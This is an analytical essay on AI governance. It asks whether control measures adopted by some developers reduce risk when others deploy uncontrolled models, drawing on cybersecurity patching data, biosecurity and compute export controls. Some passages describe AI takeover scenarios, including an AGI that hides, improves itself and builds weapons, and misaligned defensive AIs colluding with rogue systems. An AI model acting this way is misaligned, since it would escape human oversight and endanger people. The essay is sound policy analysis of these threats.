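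The claim is weaker if the later model is easier to run. A model that needs a rack of expensive chips might have a few thousand operators. An equally capable later model that runs on a laptop could have millions, which would make its release the more dangerous one.

The claim is also weaker for loss of control, the risk that worried Dickson. If that risk comes from goals a model acquired in training, ten separately trained models give ten chances for one of them to have harmful goals, while a thousand copies of one well-behaved model might create almost no such risk. The claim is somewhat stronger when operators modify the models they download, because each modified version is partly a new chance for harmful goals to arise, and one popular model can have many modified versions.

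### The unilateralist's curse

If one release is enough to spread a capability, it matters how likely at least one developer is to release it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg show in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016) that such a release can be likely even if every developer means well.

They consider *N* agents who can each take an action that affects everyone. Each agent estimates the action's value, with some random error, and acts only if the estimate is positive. Suppose the action is actually harmful, and each agent has a probability *p* of mistakenly thinking it is beneficial. The chance that at least one goes ahead is

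1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>.

If ten developers each have an independent 5% chance of misjudging a dangerous model as safe to publish, the chance that at least one publishes it is about 40%. The most optimistic developer decides for everyone. With more developers, the most optimistic estimate of the model's safety also tends to be further above the truth.

The problem is worse for actions that nobody can undo, such as publishing a model's weights. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, who released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859 because he thought a few would do little harm. Rabbits soon became one of the country's worst pests.

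The curse can also work against safeguards that need everyone's participation. If each of ten developers has a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting a useful safety agreement, there is a 40% chance that at least one stays out, even if none of them is greedy or reckless.

Bostrom and colleagues recommend a principle of conformity, under which people in this position would be less willing to act alone. They could hold a majority vote, follow existing institutions, or demand stronger evidence before acting. In a version of their model where typical errors are as large as typical differences in value, a sole agent should proceed if the estimated benefit is above zero. With four agents, each should proceed only if its estimate exceeds one standard deviation. An introduction to AI governance from AI Safety Fundamentals suggests another option, which is to reduce the number of independent decision-makers,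 for example through mergers or joint projects. Going from ten developers to five would lower the chance of a mistaken release from 40% to 23%.

Voting, the best remedy for the curse, works very well if the developers' errors are independent. The chance that at least six of the ten make the same mistake is then about three in a million. But if all ten rely on the same flawed test, they will all be wrong together. The curse is then weaker, because the chance of a mistaken release is only 5%, but a vote would not reduce that chance.

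The main objection is that unilateral action has often been good. Bostrom and colleagues raise it themselves, citing Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most colleagues with access to them would probably have opposed the leak. They reply that successful rebels may be easier to remember, and that past societies may have been too hostile to independent action in general. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* takes the historical record as a reason to reject their advice. The objection seems weaker for a model that could help kill millions of people, since few of history's admired rebels risked so much on their own judgement. It is stronger for ordinary open releases, where excessive caution would deny people useful technology.

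### Three kinds of harm

**Routine cybercrime** fits summation best. One uncontrolled model might help criminals steal from many businesses, but the damage grows with the number and success of the attacks, and no single operator causes a catastrophe. Premise 3 is therefore false for this harm. Partial adoption helps to the extent that criminals don't switch to less protected models. In Commey's model, even removable safeguards deter some opportunistic users, though sophisticated attackers remove them. He assumes the size of this deterrent effect rather than estimating it from crime data.

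**An engineered pathogen** is the closest of the three to the weakest-link rule. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, imagines a member of a doomsday cult asking a superhuman AI for a virus as contagious as measles and as deadly as Ebola. One success might be enough, and careful developers' refusals would not help if the cult could use another model. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo did try to bring about the apocalypse in the 1990s, and police found enough of the nerve agent sarin to kill over four million people. Its attacks killed far fewer, largely because it carried them out badly, and AI could supply the skill it lacked. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that publishing a model with expert-level virology skills would be irresponsible for this reason.

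Even here, an attacker who gets past a model's safeguards still needs materials, equipment and enough practical skill to make and spread the virus. Nielsen acknowledges that nobody knows whether such a virus is possible, and that companies could screen orders for dangerous genetic sequences. These barriers reduce the number of operators who could cause a catastrophe, which corresponds to a lower *E* in Sotos's formula. Restraint by some developers allows more time to strengthen the barriers, but does little once a sufficiently capable model is public.

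AI Safety Fundamentals describes two patterns that a takeover attempt by AI systems could follow. In one, a single organisation deploys a highly capable system with harmful goals. The risk is then concentrated in the most capable systems, so adoption of control measures by the leading developers matters most. In the other, many businesses deploy less capable systems that together gain enough power to push humans aside.

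Under the second pattern, partial adoption could be more valuable than the formula implies. If a takeover needed 10,000 uncontrolled systems to act together, keeping the number at 8,000 would prevent it. But if most of those systems were copies of one model, they might share goals and cooperate easily, so the threshold might be much lower. The threshold would also depend on how strongly other AI systems resisted.

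## Whether controlled AI systems can defend against uncontrolled ones

Premise 4 is that neither controlled systems nor other defences would stop an uncontrolled system in time. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research disputed this in his reply to Dickson. He thinks the world is better off if some developers, preferably the more powerful ones, have controlled or aligned models, even if others build misaligned systems without safeguards. The careful developers could use their models to defend against attacks from the misaligned systems. They could also compete with those systems for resources and in AI capabilities and safety research.

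An AI trying to gain power needs money, computing power and people who will work for it. If controlled systems already do most of the profitable work, less is left for it to take. The forum post *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* lists this competition among the possible defences, but also notes that an AI could get resources through crime, and that nobody knows how large a share of the economy it would need.

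Shlegeris claims only that defence helps, which can be true even if it often fails. Suppose uncontrolled systems make ten independent attempts at a catastrophe, each with a 20% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 89%. If defenders stop half of the attempts that would have succeeded, that chance falls to 65%, and if they stop nine in ten, it falls to 18%. Mediocre defence therefore reduces the risk, but defence has to be very good to make the world fairly safe.

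To defend well against uncontrolled AI systems, careful developers need a lead in capability, the willingness to use it, enough time and a tolerable offence-defence balance, which is how the resources needed to launch an attack compare with those needed to stop it. An advantage in one of these can make up for a weakness in another. If stopping an attack takes ten times the resources of launching it, defenders with twenty times the attackers' resources can still stop every attack, provided they know where to use them.

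The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes was much more pessimistic in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022). He argued that powerful, well-behaved AGIs would in many scenarios fail to protect the world from badly behaved ones. An AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can, and none existed when he wrote. Most of the evidence on present systems comes from cybersecurity, where defenders have already tried to use a lead over attackers.

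### The lag as preparation time

AISI put the lag between closed and open-weight models at four to seven months and described it as preparation time. Defenders with access to the best closed models can use that time to act before the same hacking abilities become available without safeguards.

How much defenders can do in that time depends largely on how fast people install security fixes, or patches. As an illustration, suppose a patch for some flaw exists on the day the closed model appears, and that people patch half of the remaining vulnerable systems every 60 days. After *t* days, the share still exposed is

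2<sup>−*t*/60</sup>.

That is 25% after four months and 9% after seven, so three more months would remove almost two thirds of the remaining targets. The result depends heavily on the assumptions, as the invented cases in this table show.

| Assumption | Exposed after 4 months | Exposed after 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| People patch half the remaining systems every 60 days | 25% | 9% |
| They patch half every 30 days | 6% | 1% |
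| They patch half every 60 days, but the patch comes out two months late | 50% | 18% |
| They patch half every 60 days, but nobody ever patches a fifth of the systems | 40% | 27% |

The last row is probably the most realistic. CyberScoop reports that more than 13,000 organisations studied by the telecommunications company Verizon fully fixed only 26% of the flaws that the US government lists as known to be used by attackers. That was in 2025, and the figure was 38% the year before. The median time to patch a flaw fully rose from 32 days to 43. This is shorter than the 60 days in the example, but it presumably leaves out flaws that the organisations never finished patching.

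Organisations have some good reasons to patch slowly. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) explains that security teams often need to test a patch first in case it crashes their systems, and that many patches require downtime. Most cyberattacks target known flaws that companies haven't patched. A capable model makes these attacks easier, but a defender can prevent them by installing the patch, without needing a better model.

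### Giving defenders the best model first

In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to trusted defenders through a programme called Project Glasswing. These were about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 more would join. This is close to what Shlegeris had in mind, since a leading developer used a closed model to strengthen everyone's defences before weaker developers caught up.

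Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Anthropic and its partners used the model to find more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in the first weeks. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

Fixing the flaws was much slower, at least in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. By 22 May, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. A patch took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up. Companies patched their own code faster, fixing over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks with Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model that anyone could buy access to.

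The open-source backlog then grew. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports an analysis by Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck. By 2 November Anthropic counted 37,966 findings, most of them unchecked. Its public ledger contained 5,276 after Garrity removed duplicates and withdrawn reports, and he could find only 217 of those, about 4%, listed as fixed. The true share is probably somewhat higher, since maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, and the count leaves out what Glasswing's partners fixed in their own products. Still, the ledger gained 4,613 findings between September and November and only 15 fixes.

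Poor reports make the backlog worse. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool cURL, received 45 reports from Anthropic. He had examined 34 of them by early November, and 19 of those described no vulnerability.

So the careful developer had the lead and was willing to use it, but there were too few people to check reports and write patches. AI can help with this too. Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) notes that Canonical, the company behind the Ubuntu operating system, now lets some customers install AI-written patches before its engineers finish reviewing them. These customers accept a higher chance of a faulty patch so that they are exposed for less time.

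### Whether finding more flaws favours the defender

An unpatched flaw is dangerous only if someone exploits it. According to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026), researchers catalogued roughly 95,000 vulnerabilities in 2026 up to mid-November, and only about 200 of them were on the US list of flaws that attackers have used, so the thousands of unfixed Glasswing findings are less alarming than they look. However, the list includes only attacks that someone noticed, and a cheap, capable model could make it worthwhile to exploit flaws that attackers used to ignore.

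Successful defense also depends on whether attackers find the same flaws as defenders. Suppose defenders fix 90% of the exploitable flaws in a program, and an attacker then finds ten of the original flaws at random. There is a 65% chance that at least one is still open. If both sides tend to find the same flaws, that chance is much lower, because defenders have already fixed most of what the attacker can find.

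There is some evidence that separate searches turn up some of the same security flaws. The team behind OpenSSH, a program for logging in to computers remotely, has seen several cases in which AI tools found a flaw and another researcher later found it independently. This makes each fix more valuable but also more urgent, since someone else may be about to find the same flaw. OpenSSH now plans to release fixes more often instead of saving them up.

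New generations of models also seem to keep finding flaws that earlier ones missed. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Cyber found 81 serious vulnerabilities in Firefox, which Mozilla had already hardened with several earlier frontier models. Like Anthropic, OpenAI at first limited access to approved customers. If this pattern holds for each new generation, defenders have to make good use of every lag between controlled and uncontrolled deployment, and a single generation that appears first in an uncontrolled deployment could undo much of their work.

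In the long run, defenders might get ahead of attackers. Anthropic expects that developers will eventually use models like Mythos to catch flaws before they release their software. The multipolar post also mentions formal verification, which means mathematically proving that a program behaves as specified. A proof can rule out a whole class of flaws, so even a stronger model would find none of them, although attackers could still exploit anything the specification left out. It is unclear how defenders will fare until most important software is secured in these ways.

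### When a fix helps the attacker

Attackers can also learn from a published fix where the flaw was. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could exploit this in Firefox, because Mozilla publishes fixes to the code before it delivers them to users (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*). Using only information that was public at the time, the model produced working attacks on all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. The attacks could have stolen files from a user who merely visited a web page.

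Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing and took less than two days, though the research on Firefox cost more than $100,000 in total. Ament and colleagues spent about as much on Google's Chrome without success, and think a stronger open model might do better. They caution that they are not making a claim about the overall balance between offence and defence.

Older flaws can be cheaper to exploit. Kumari reports that in Anthropic's tests, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash built an attack from Chrome flaws that were already public. Building it cost $20.40 and took 20 minutes of a person's attention.

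Normal patching takes much longer than two days. In the 60-day example, 98% of systems would still be exposed two days after the fix became public. Browsers update much faster than most software, and Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week, but even a week may be too long. Criminals have begun to automate this work too. According to Help Net Security, Google said in November that at least one attack operation no longer needs a human to turn a new patch into a working attack.

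Months of preparation before an open model catches up are therefore more valuable than the same number of months afterward. If people install a fix while only trusted defenders have a capable model, few attackers can exploit the systems that are still exposed. Once anyone can download such a model, attackers can exploit a flaw within two days of the fix being published, before many people have installed it. Ament and colleagues suggest that developers keep fixes private until they are ready to deliver them, which is harder for open-source projects because they normally work in public.

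The balance between offence and defence depends on whether the attack or the fix reaches users first, so the low price of an attack doesn't prove that offence has the advantage. An attacker who pays $1,000 for an attack can reuse it on anyone running the vulnerable version of Firefox, but Mozilla can write a fix once and deliver it to about 200 million users. Defence looks fairly strong for a browser that updates itself, but much weaker for a hospital's old equipment, which someone has to update by hand.

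### Open weights as a defensive resource

More than 70 companies had signed the July 2026 letter against restricting open-weight models. The best support for their argument that open models also help defenders comes from Hugging Face, which used open models to investigate the July attack after closed ones refused to help. The Next Web reports that one of the open models was GLM-5.2, which was almost certainly weaker than the models that carried out the attack. Defenders can evidently do useful work without having more capable models than their attackers.

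Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Other open tools help defenders too. Cisco has released open-weight models that search code for vulnerabilities, and Z.ai said in August that its GLM models had found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, according to Axios. AISI points out that an organisation can host an open model privately without sending data to the model's developer. This matters in investigations, where the evidence may include passwords and customers' records.

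Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls Delangue's argument overstated. He says equal access doesn't benefit attackers and defenders equally, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. The attackers who benefit include people with no other source of a capable model, and some groups already use open tools. In the week that Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, security researchers reported that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government.

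The Hugging Face case supports better access for defenders more clearly than it supports open release. The closed models failed because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program partly addresses this problem by letting approved security professionals use Anthropic's models without some of the usual restrictions. If many more organisations had such approval before an attack, they could use stronger models than the open ones without helping attackers. At present the open-weights companies' argument is reasonable, because Glasswing had about 200 member organisations after its expansion, and most of the world's hospitals, schools and small firms have no comparable access.

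### Adaptation buffers

If open models will catch up anyway, preparing for that may be better than trying to prevent it. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the period between when a capability appears at the frontier and when it becomes widely available. During that period, society can see what malicious people will soon be able to do and prepare for it.

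Her argument depends on distinguishing two kinds of policy target. A frontier target is the most advanced system at any given time. Training one takes so much computing power that few actors can do it, and governments can keep track of those few. A fixed-capability target is a set level of ability, such as being able to help a novice attack a power grid. The cost of reaching that level keeps falling, so a government trying to stop anyone from reaching it would have to watch more and more people.

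Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a small nuclear weapon kept shrinking, until anyone with a large enough plot of land came under suspicion because soil contains traces of uranium. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* argues that nuclear controls were enforceable partly because weapons depend on enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck. Even so, those controls required decades of diplomacy and some military confrontation.

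Toner values the existing delay before open models catch up on dangerous capabilities, and supports limited efforts to lengthen it. Better forecasting would also give people more time to prepare, because they could start before a capability arrived. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) similarly presents adaptation as a complement to restrictions on what AI systems can do.

Many of the preparations don't require AI. Toner, who says she is not an expert in the field, suggests, for example, teaching operators of critical infrastructure about the attacks they will soon face, helping them improve their security, and planning how the economy would recover from a major attack. These measures would help even if controlled systems were no better than uncontrolled ones, so they weaken premise 4 in a way that Shlegeris's reply does not.

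Toner accepts that buffers could be too short if AI advances very quickly. One reason is that preparations would overlap. With a six-month lag and a new dangerous capability every year, society would be preparing for at most one at a time. If new capabilities came every two months instead, the same officials and engineers would be preparing for three at once.

She also says that her argument covers misuse, not AI systems that try to take over. Societies have often adapted to tools that made bad actors more powerful, but they have no experience with machines more capable than people. Some of her measures would probably still help against a moderately capable rogue system, since a patched server is harder for any attacker to break into.

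### Biological defence

Biology has no close equivalent of a software patch. A software company can send one fix to millions of computers within hours, and the flaw is gone from every computer that installs it. The nearest equivalent for people is a vaccine, which someone has to develop, test, manufacture and give to people one at a time, while the disease may be spreading.

This makes it much harder to use a lag of months. If a defence takes three years to put in place and an open model with the dangerous ability arrives after six months, people are exposed for two and a half years. Finding out in advance that people are vulnerable to a type of virus also doesn't let defenders remove the vulnerability, as Mozilla can with a flaw in Firefox.

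The multipolar post estimates the balance between offence and defence in several areas. It rates biology as strongly offence-dominant and cybersecurity as moderately so, but describes these ratings as speculative. For biology, much depends on whether defenders could detect a new pathogen as fast as attackers could create one.

Monitoring how people use AI models will become less and less useful. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* argues that capable models running on local hardware have made it largely impossible to detect misuse for weapons of mass destruction. The developer of a closed model can still notice suspicious requests on its own servers, but a malicious user has little reason to send them there if an open model is good enough.

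Most of the measures Toner suggests would work against many pathogens. Companies that make DNA could screen their orders. Governments could stockpile protective equipment, detect outbreaks sooner, and pay for antiviral drugs and vaccines that work against whole families of viruses. These measures come closest to patching in advance, because nobody has to know which virus is coming. But they are slow and expensive, so governments would have to start well before the danger was obvious. Toner thought the buffer for one capability, helping novices create known pathogens, had already begun by early 2025.

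A controlled AI system could speed up some of this work, such as analysing disease data or designing vaccines, but it couldn't do the manufacturing and distribution by itself. A lead in AI capability is therefore less of an advantage in biology than in cybersecurity, which makes premise 4 more plausible there.

### Very powerful systems

Byrnes gives four reasons why well-behaved AGIs might fail to defend the world: offence may be easier than defence, people may not trust the good AGIs enough, the defenders may lack resources, and it may be necessary to stop bad AGIs from being created. He doubts that better cybersecurity, global coordination or a more resilient society would solve these problems.

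Some of this applies to much weaker systems than the ones he had in mind. An engineered pathogen could favour the attacker even if the AI that helped design it were no more capable than a good scientist. Trust is already a problem too, because developers can't be sure what goals their systems have. A defensive AI that has to ask a person before every action would respond slowly, while one with free access to thousands of networks would be dangerous if it were misaligned, and might even cooperate with the system it was supposed to stop. Shlegeris's reply is therefore stronger for aligned defenders than for ones that are merely controlled.

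The law restricts defenders too. The multipolar post points out that people are legally responsible for what a defensive AI does, so it can't break into other people's computers or seize money as an attacking AI can. To shut down a rogue system on someone else's server, a defender would need the owner's consent or perhaps police powers, which don't extend abroad. Operating legally also gives defenders advantages, including staff, money, public credibility and help from the authorities. Governments could give defensive AI more freedom, but looser rules might themselves endanger the public.

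Byrnes's point about resources is the hardest to apply to the present. The developers with the most computing power are also among those with the most control measures, so the more careful side currently has more resources. This could change if a less careful company took the lead, or if defenders had to protect every possible target while an attacker needed to hit only one.

Prevention depends most on assumptions about very powerful systems. Defence can come too late only if an uncontrolled AGI can do irreversible damage before anyone responds, or can become too strong to stop. In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, Seth Herd describes such a case, in which someone tells an AGI to hide, improve itself and take over. It builds its own factories, perhaps underground, and develops new weapons until it has one that works. Network security would not help much, because the AGI could do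 most of this away from the networks that defenders watch.

Herd's scenario requires an AGI that can improve itself repeatedly and run an industrial base without people noticing. Nobody has shown that this is possible, though robotics and AI are both advancing quickly. The outcome also depends on what the defenders' AGIs do in the meantime. If they start out four times as capable and double in capability every four months, a hidden AGI that doubles every three months would need two years to catch up. A hidden AGI might grow faster than the defenders' because it ignores laws and safety precautions, or more slowly because it has to work in secret with far less computing power. If it grows more slowly, it never catches up, which is roughly what Kokotajlo expects.

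A lead in general capability may not be enough if one kind of attack is very hard to stop. The multipolar post argues that if attackers can win in a single area, and that is sufficient for a takeover, defending every other area successfully won't save the defenders. Excellent cybersecurity would not protect anyone from a pathogen, for example. This is a good reason to build several layers of defence against each type of attack, so that an attack can still be stopped if one layer fails.

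Byrnes concludes that only extreme measures might work. He considers forcibly preventing anyone from building AGI, handing defence to friendly AGIs that people could no longer correct or shut down, and building an enormous defence system after an AGI has caused a catastrophe. He thinks people are unlikely to carry out any of these successfully.

The need to act pre-emptively against uncontrolled AI systems depends on the balance between offence and defence. As *Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict* explains, if defence is easier than offence, building defences makes at least as much sense as attacking first, and a pre-emptive strike is necessary only against a threat that nobody can realistically defend against. Current hacking tools are not such a threat, because defenders can stop most of their attacks by installing patches quickly. A pathogen might be one for a few years, until better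 vaccines and screening are ready, and keeping the most dangerous models from spreading would be very valuable during that time.

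## Limiting who can obtain the computing power for advanced AI

To keep the most dangerous models from spreading, governments need some way to constrain developers who won't adopt control measures voluntarily. Building an advanced model requires data, algorithms, skilled people and computing power (compute). Data and algorithms are hard to restrict because they are easy to copy. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue that compute is much easier to govern.

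Large-scale training is detectable because it takes thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that uses a lot of electricity. Compute is also excludable, since a supplier can refuse to deliver chips, whereas nobody can take back a published algorithm. It is quantifiable, so a government can set a numerical limit and check compliance. Very few companies make advanced chips or the equipment for producing them, and only the Dutch company ASML sells the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits.

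Sastry and colleagues consider limits on access to computing power only a partial solution. They recommend exempting small-scale computing, and they accept that a specialised model trained with little computing power could still be dangerous.

Compute governance also works much better on some actors than on others, because they get their computing power in different ways. The actors who might run advanced AI without control measures include a rival company in the careful developer's own country, a rival state and a person with downloaded weights.

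### Export controls and rented chips

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, though it keeps changing the details. It has since allowed sales of one powerful chip, Nvidia's H200 (The Straits Times, *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling*), but Nvidia said in August 2026 that it earned almost nothing from sales to Chinese data centres (The Standard, *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*).

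A Chinese company can get around an export ban by renting chips in another country. In Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026), Senator Tim Scott cites reports that Chinese developers were doing this in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand.

A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close this gap. Suppliers now need a licence to ship advanced chips to any data centre in the world that they know will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or about 20 other countries (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). The limit is roughly the maximum output of 750 Nvidia H100 chips (The Vanguard USA, *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, 2026). Data centres that share a workload count as one.

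According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), "knowing" something under the US licensing rule includes being aware that it is highly probable, so suppliers can't avoid the rule by not asking questions. They have to ask whether a foreign data centre's customers are restricted companies, and treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign. Data centres that already provide more computing power than the limit have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also covers a middleman who trains a model on rented chips and then supplies it to a restricted company.

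These checks establish who owns a customer but don't assess how carefully it runs its models, so an American company with no monitoring would pass. A government could instead allow cloud providers to rent large amounts of compute only to customers with control measures. This would put pressure on a domestic rival, but it would miss developers that own their data centres.

Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that the same rule also rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which included export controls on the weights of some of the most advanced models. The government had never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule.

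### Reporting thresholds

Ordinary law is a better way to reach a rival company in the same country. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama, Chen and Xu, 2026) summarises four sets of provisions for frontier developers: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315 and the European Union's code of practice.

Laws on advanced AI often use training compute to decide which developers they cover. California's threshold is 10<sup>26</sup> operations, including any later fine-tuning. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. California requires developers above its threshold to report serious incidents, and large ones must also publish a safety policy, but none of them need permission to train.

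That makes a careless domestic company more visible but doesn't force it to be careful. It could still help, because the companies that have disclosed least about their internal safeguards are hard to pressure when outsiders don't know what those safeguards are.

A training-compute threshold at California's level may be too high. By ChinaTalk's estimate, the largest Chinese training runs had used about a fifth of that many operations, so the threshold would have missed models that were only months behind the frontier.

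### Smuggling and chip location checks

Export controls also fail if people move chips illegally after a sale. On 3 December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips. Nvidia sells chips to computer makers, which sell complete machines to data centres and cloud providers. Huang said the smuggled chips came from "our customers' customers' customer", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

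Huang denied that Nvidia had knowingly diverted any chips. He also said the company had found no proof that Megaspeed, a customer in Singapore, had smuggled chips to China, though Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed after some attempts to inspect shipments failed. The Justice Department is investigating.

The total amount of chip smuggling is unclear. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reports that Nvidia has described the known diversion as tiny compared with the computing capacity China already has.

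Even if Nvidia is right, smuggling that hardly changes the balance between two countries could still supply one dangerous project. If a chip costs $40,000 including its share of the server, a billion dollars buys 25,000 of them. An H100 can do about 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations per second in training, or 40% of its maximum, so 25,000 could finish a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in just under four months.

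The proposed Chip Security Act would require chipmakers to know where their advanced chips are. They could use site inspections, sworn statements or signals from the chips, which are the hardest to evade. In one design, a trusted server sends a message to the chip and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the reply to make the chip seem further away, but can't make it seem closer.

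The chip industry's trade association called the bill's requirements potentially unworkable. But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them.

On 30 November, Nvidia said it would require some foreign cloud providers to use its tracking tool, which already covered more than 100,000 chips, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Those chips are probably a small share of the total, since Senator Elizabeth Warren put Nvidia's advanced chip sales to China alone at nearly a million.

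The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that the Senate's version of the annual defence bill includes the Chip Security Act. The Act, which had not become law by early December, would let the government locate a smuggled chip but not switch it off. Foster plans to propose a stricter system next year, in which each advanced chip would have to verify a licence before connecting. Governments could go further by agreeing on a limit on training and inspecting each other's data centres to verify compliance.

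The table shows how each measure would affect the three actors.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Rival company in the same country | Rival state | Person with downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | In force | No direct effect | Slow it down | Almost no effect |
| Customer checks | Required for foreign data centres under the export rule | No direct effect | Make renting harder | Almost no effect |
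| Reporting thresholds | California and the EU have them | Make it more visible | Affect its companies only if they fall under those laws | No effect |
| Chip location checks | Nvidia requires them of some customers; a bill would go further | Little effect | Make smuggling harder | Almost no effect |
| Verified limits on training | Proposed | Would apply to it | Would apply if the state joined | Could prevent new models but not recall old ones |

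### How quickly a threshold goes out of date

If a capability takes *C*<sub>0</sub> operations now, and better algorithms and data cut the requirement by a factor of *r* each year, then after *t* years it takes

*C*(*t*) = *C*<sub>0</sub>/*r<sup>t</sup>*.

If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, a capability that took 10<sup>26</sup> operations takes about 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> two years later. A threshold set at 10<sup>26</sup> would then miss models that have the same dangerous ability but used about a ninth of the compute.

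Recent estimates of *r* are mostly higher. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study that put it between 2 and 6. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a central estimate of 6, though results from different model families ranged from 1 to 50. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a guess of about 10 once post-training is included, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2 and 50.

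This table shows what each rate would mean for a capability that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations today. The third column assumes a developer with 750 H100 chips, roughly what the new export rule lets a restricted company rent without a licence. Those chips would need more than ten years to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Operations needed after two years | Training time on 750 H100s after two years | Delay from having a tenth of the compute |
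|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 2.6 years | 3.3 years |
| 3-fold | 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 14 months | 2.1 years |
| 6-fold | 2.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 3.5 months | 15 months |
| 10-fold | 10<sup>24</sup> | 39 days | 12 months |
| 50-fold | 4 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 1.5 days | 7 months |

The last column shows how long efficiency gains take to make up for missing chips. If export controls leave a country with 1/*k* of the compute it would otherwise have, it reaches a given capability log *k*/log *r* years later. With Epoch AI's best guess for *r*, cutting compute to a tenth delays the country by a year. That could give defenders very useful time to patch software, but the country would still get the capability eventually.

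All these estimates are uncertain. Researchers often have to guess how much compute a model took, and benchmark scores can exaggerate progress if developers train for the tests. Estimates also tend to assume that all developers have equally good methods at any given time, which is false.

Small developers might also gain less from algorithmic progress than the averages suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM, and found that the Transformer's advantage grew with the size of the training run. Epoch AI reports that the advantage was about 6-fold at 10<sup>15</sup> operations and 26-fold at 3 × 10<sup>16</sup>, and would exceed 20,000-fold at 10<sup>23</sup> if the trend continued. If most progress works this way, someone with a few chips benefits much less from it than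 a company with a huge data centre.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats this as moderate evidence that limiting algorithmic progress won't work without limits on compute too. It also supports compute governance, because a cap on compute would slow some of the efficiency gains that would otherwise erode the cap. However, the result for 10<sup>23</sup> operations extrapolates from experiments at least 100,000 times smaller. Epoch AI also attributes much of the progress to better data, which probably helps small developers too. DistilBERT, a small language model and an early example of distillation, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with about 3% of the training compute.

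The largest training runs are growing about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so a fixed threshold covers more and more of the leading companies' models. It also misses a growing number of models with older but still dangerous abilities. Missing them is a serious problem if the aim is to prevent a particular catastrophe, but a smaller one if the aim is to supervise the leading companies.

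### Limits based on what a model has learned

One alternative is to limit a measure closer to capability. Before post-training, language models learn by predicting text, and their loss measures how badly they do it. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki proposed that developers agree not to go below a certain loss until they have better ways to understand and monitor AI. Developers could use a more efficient algorithm to get around a compute limit, but not a loss limit, because the algorithm would lower the loss.

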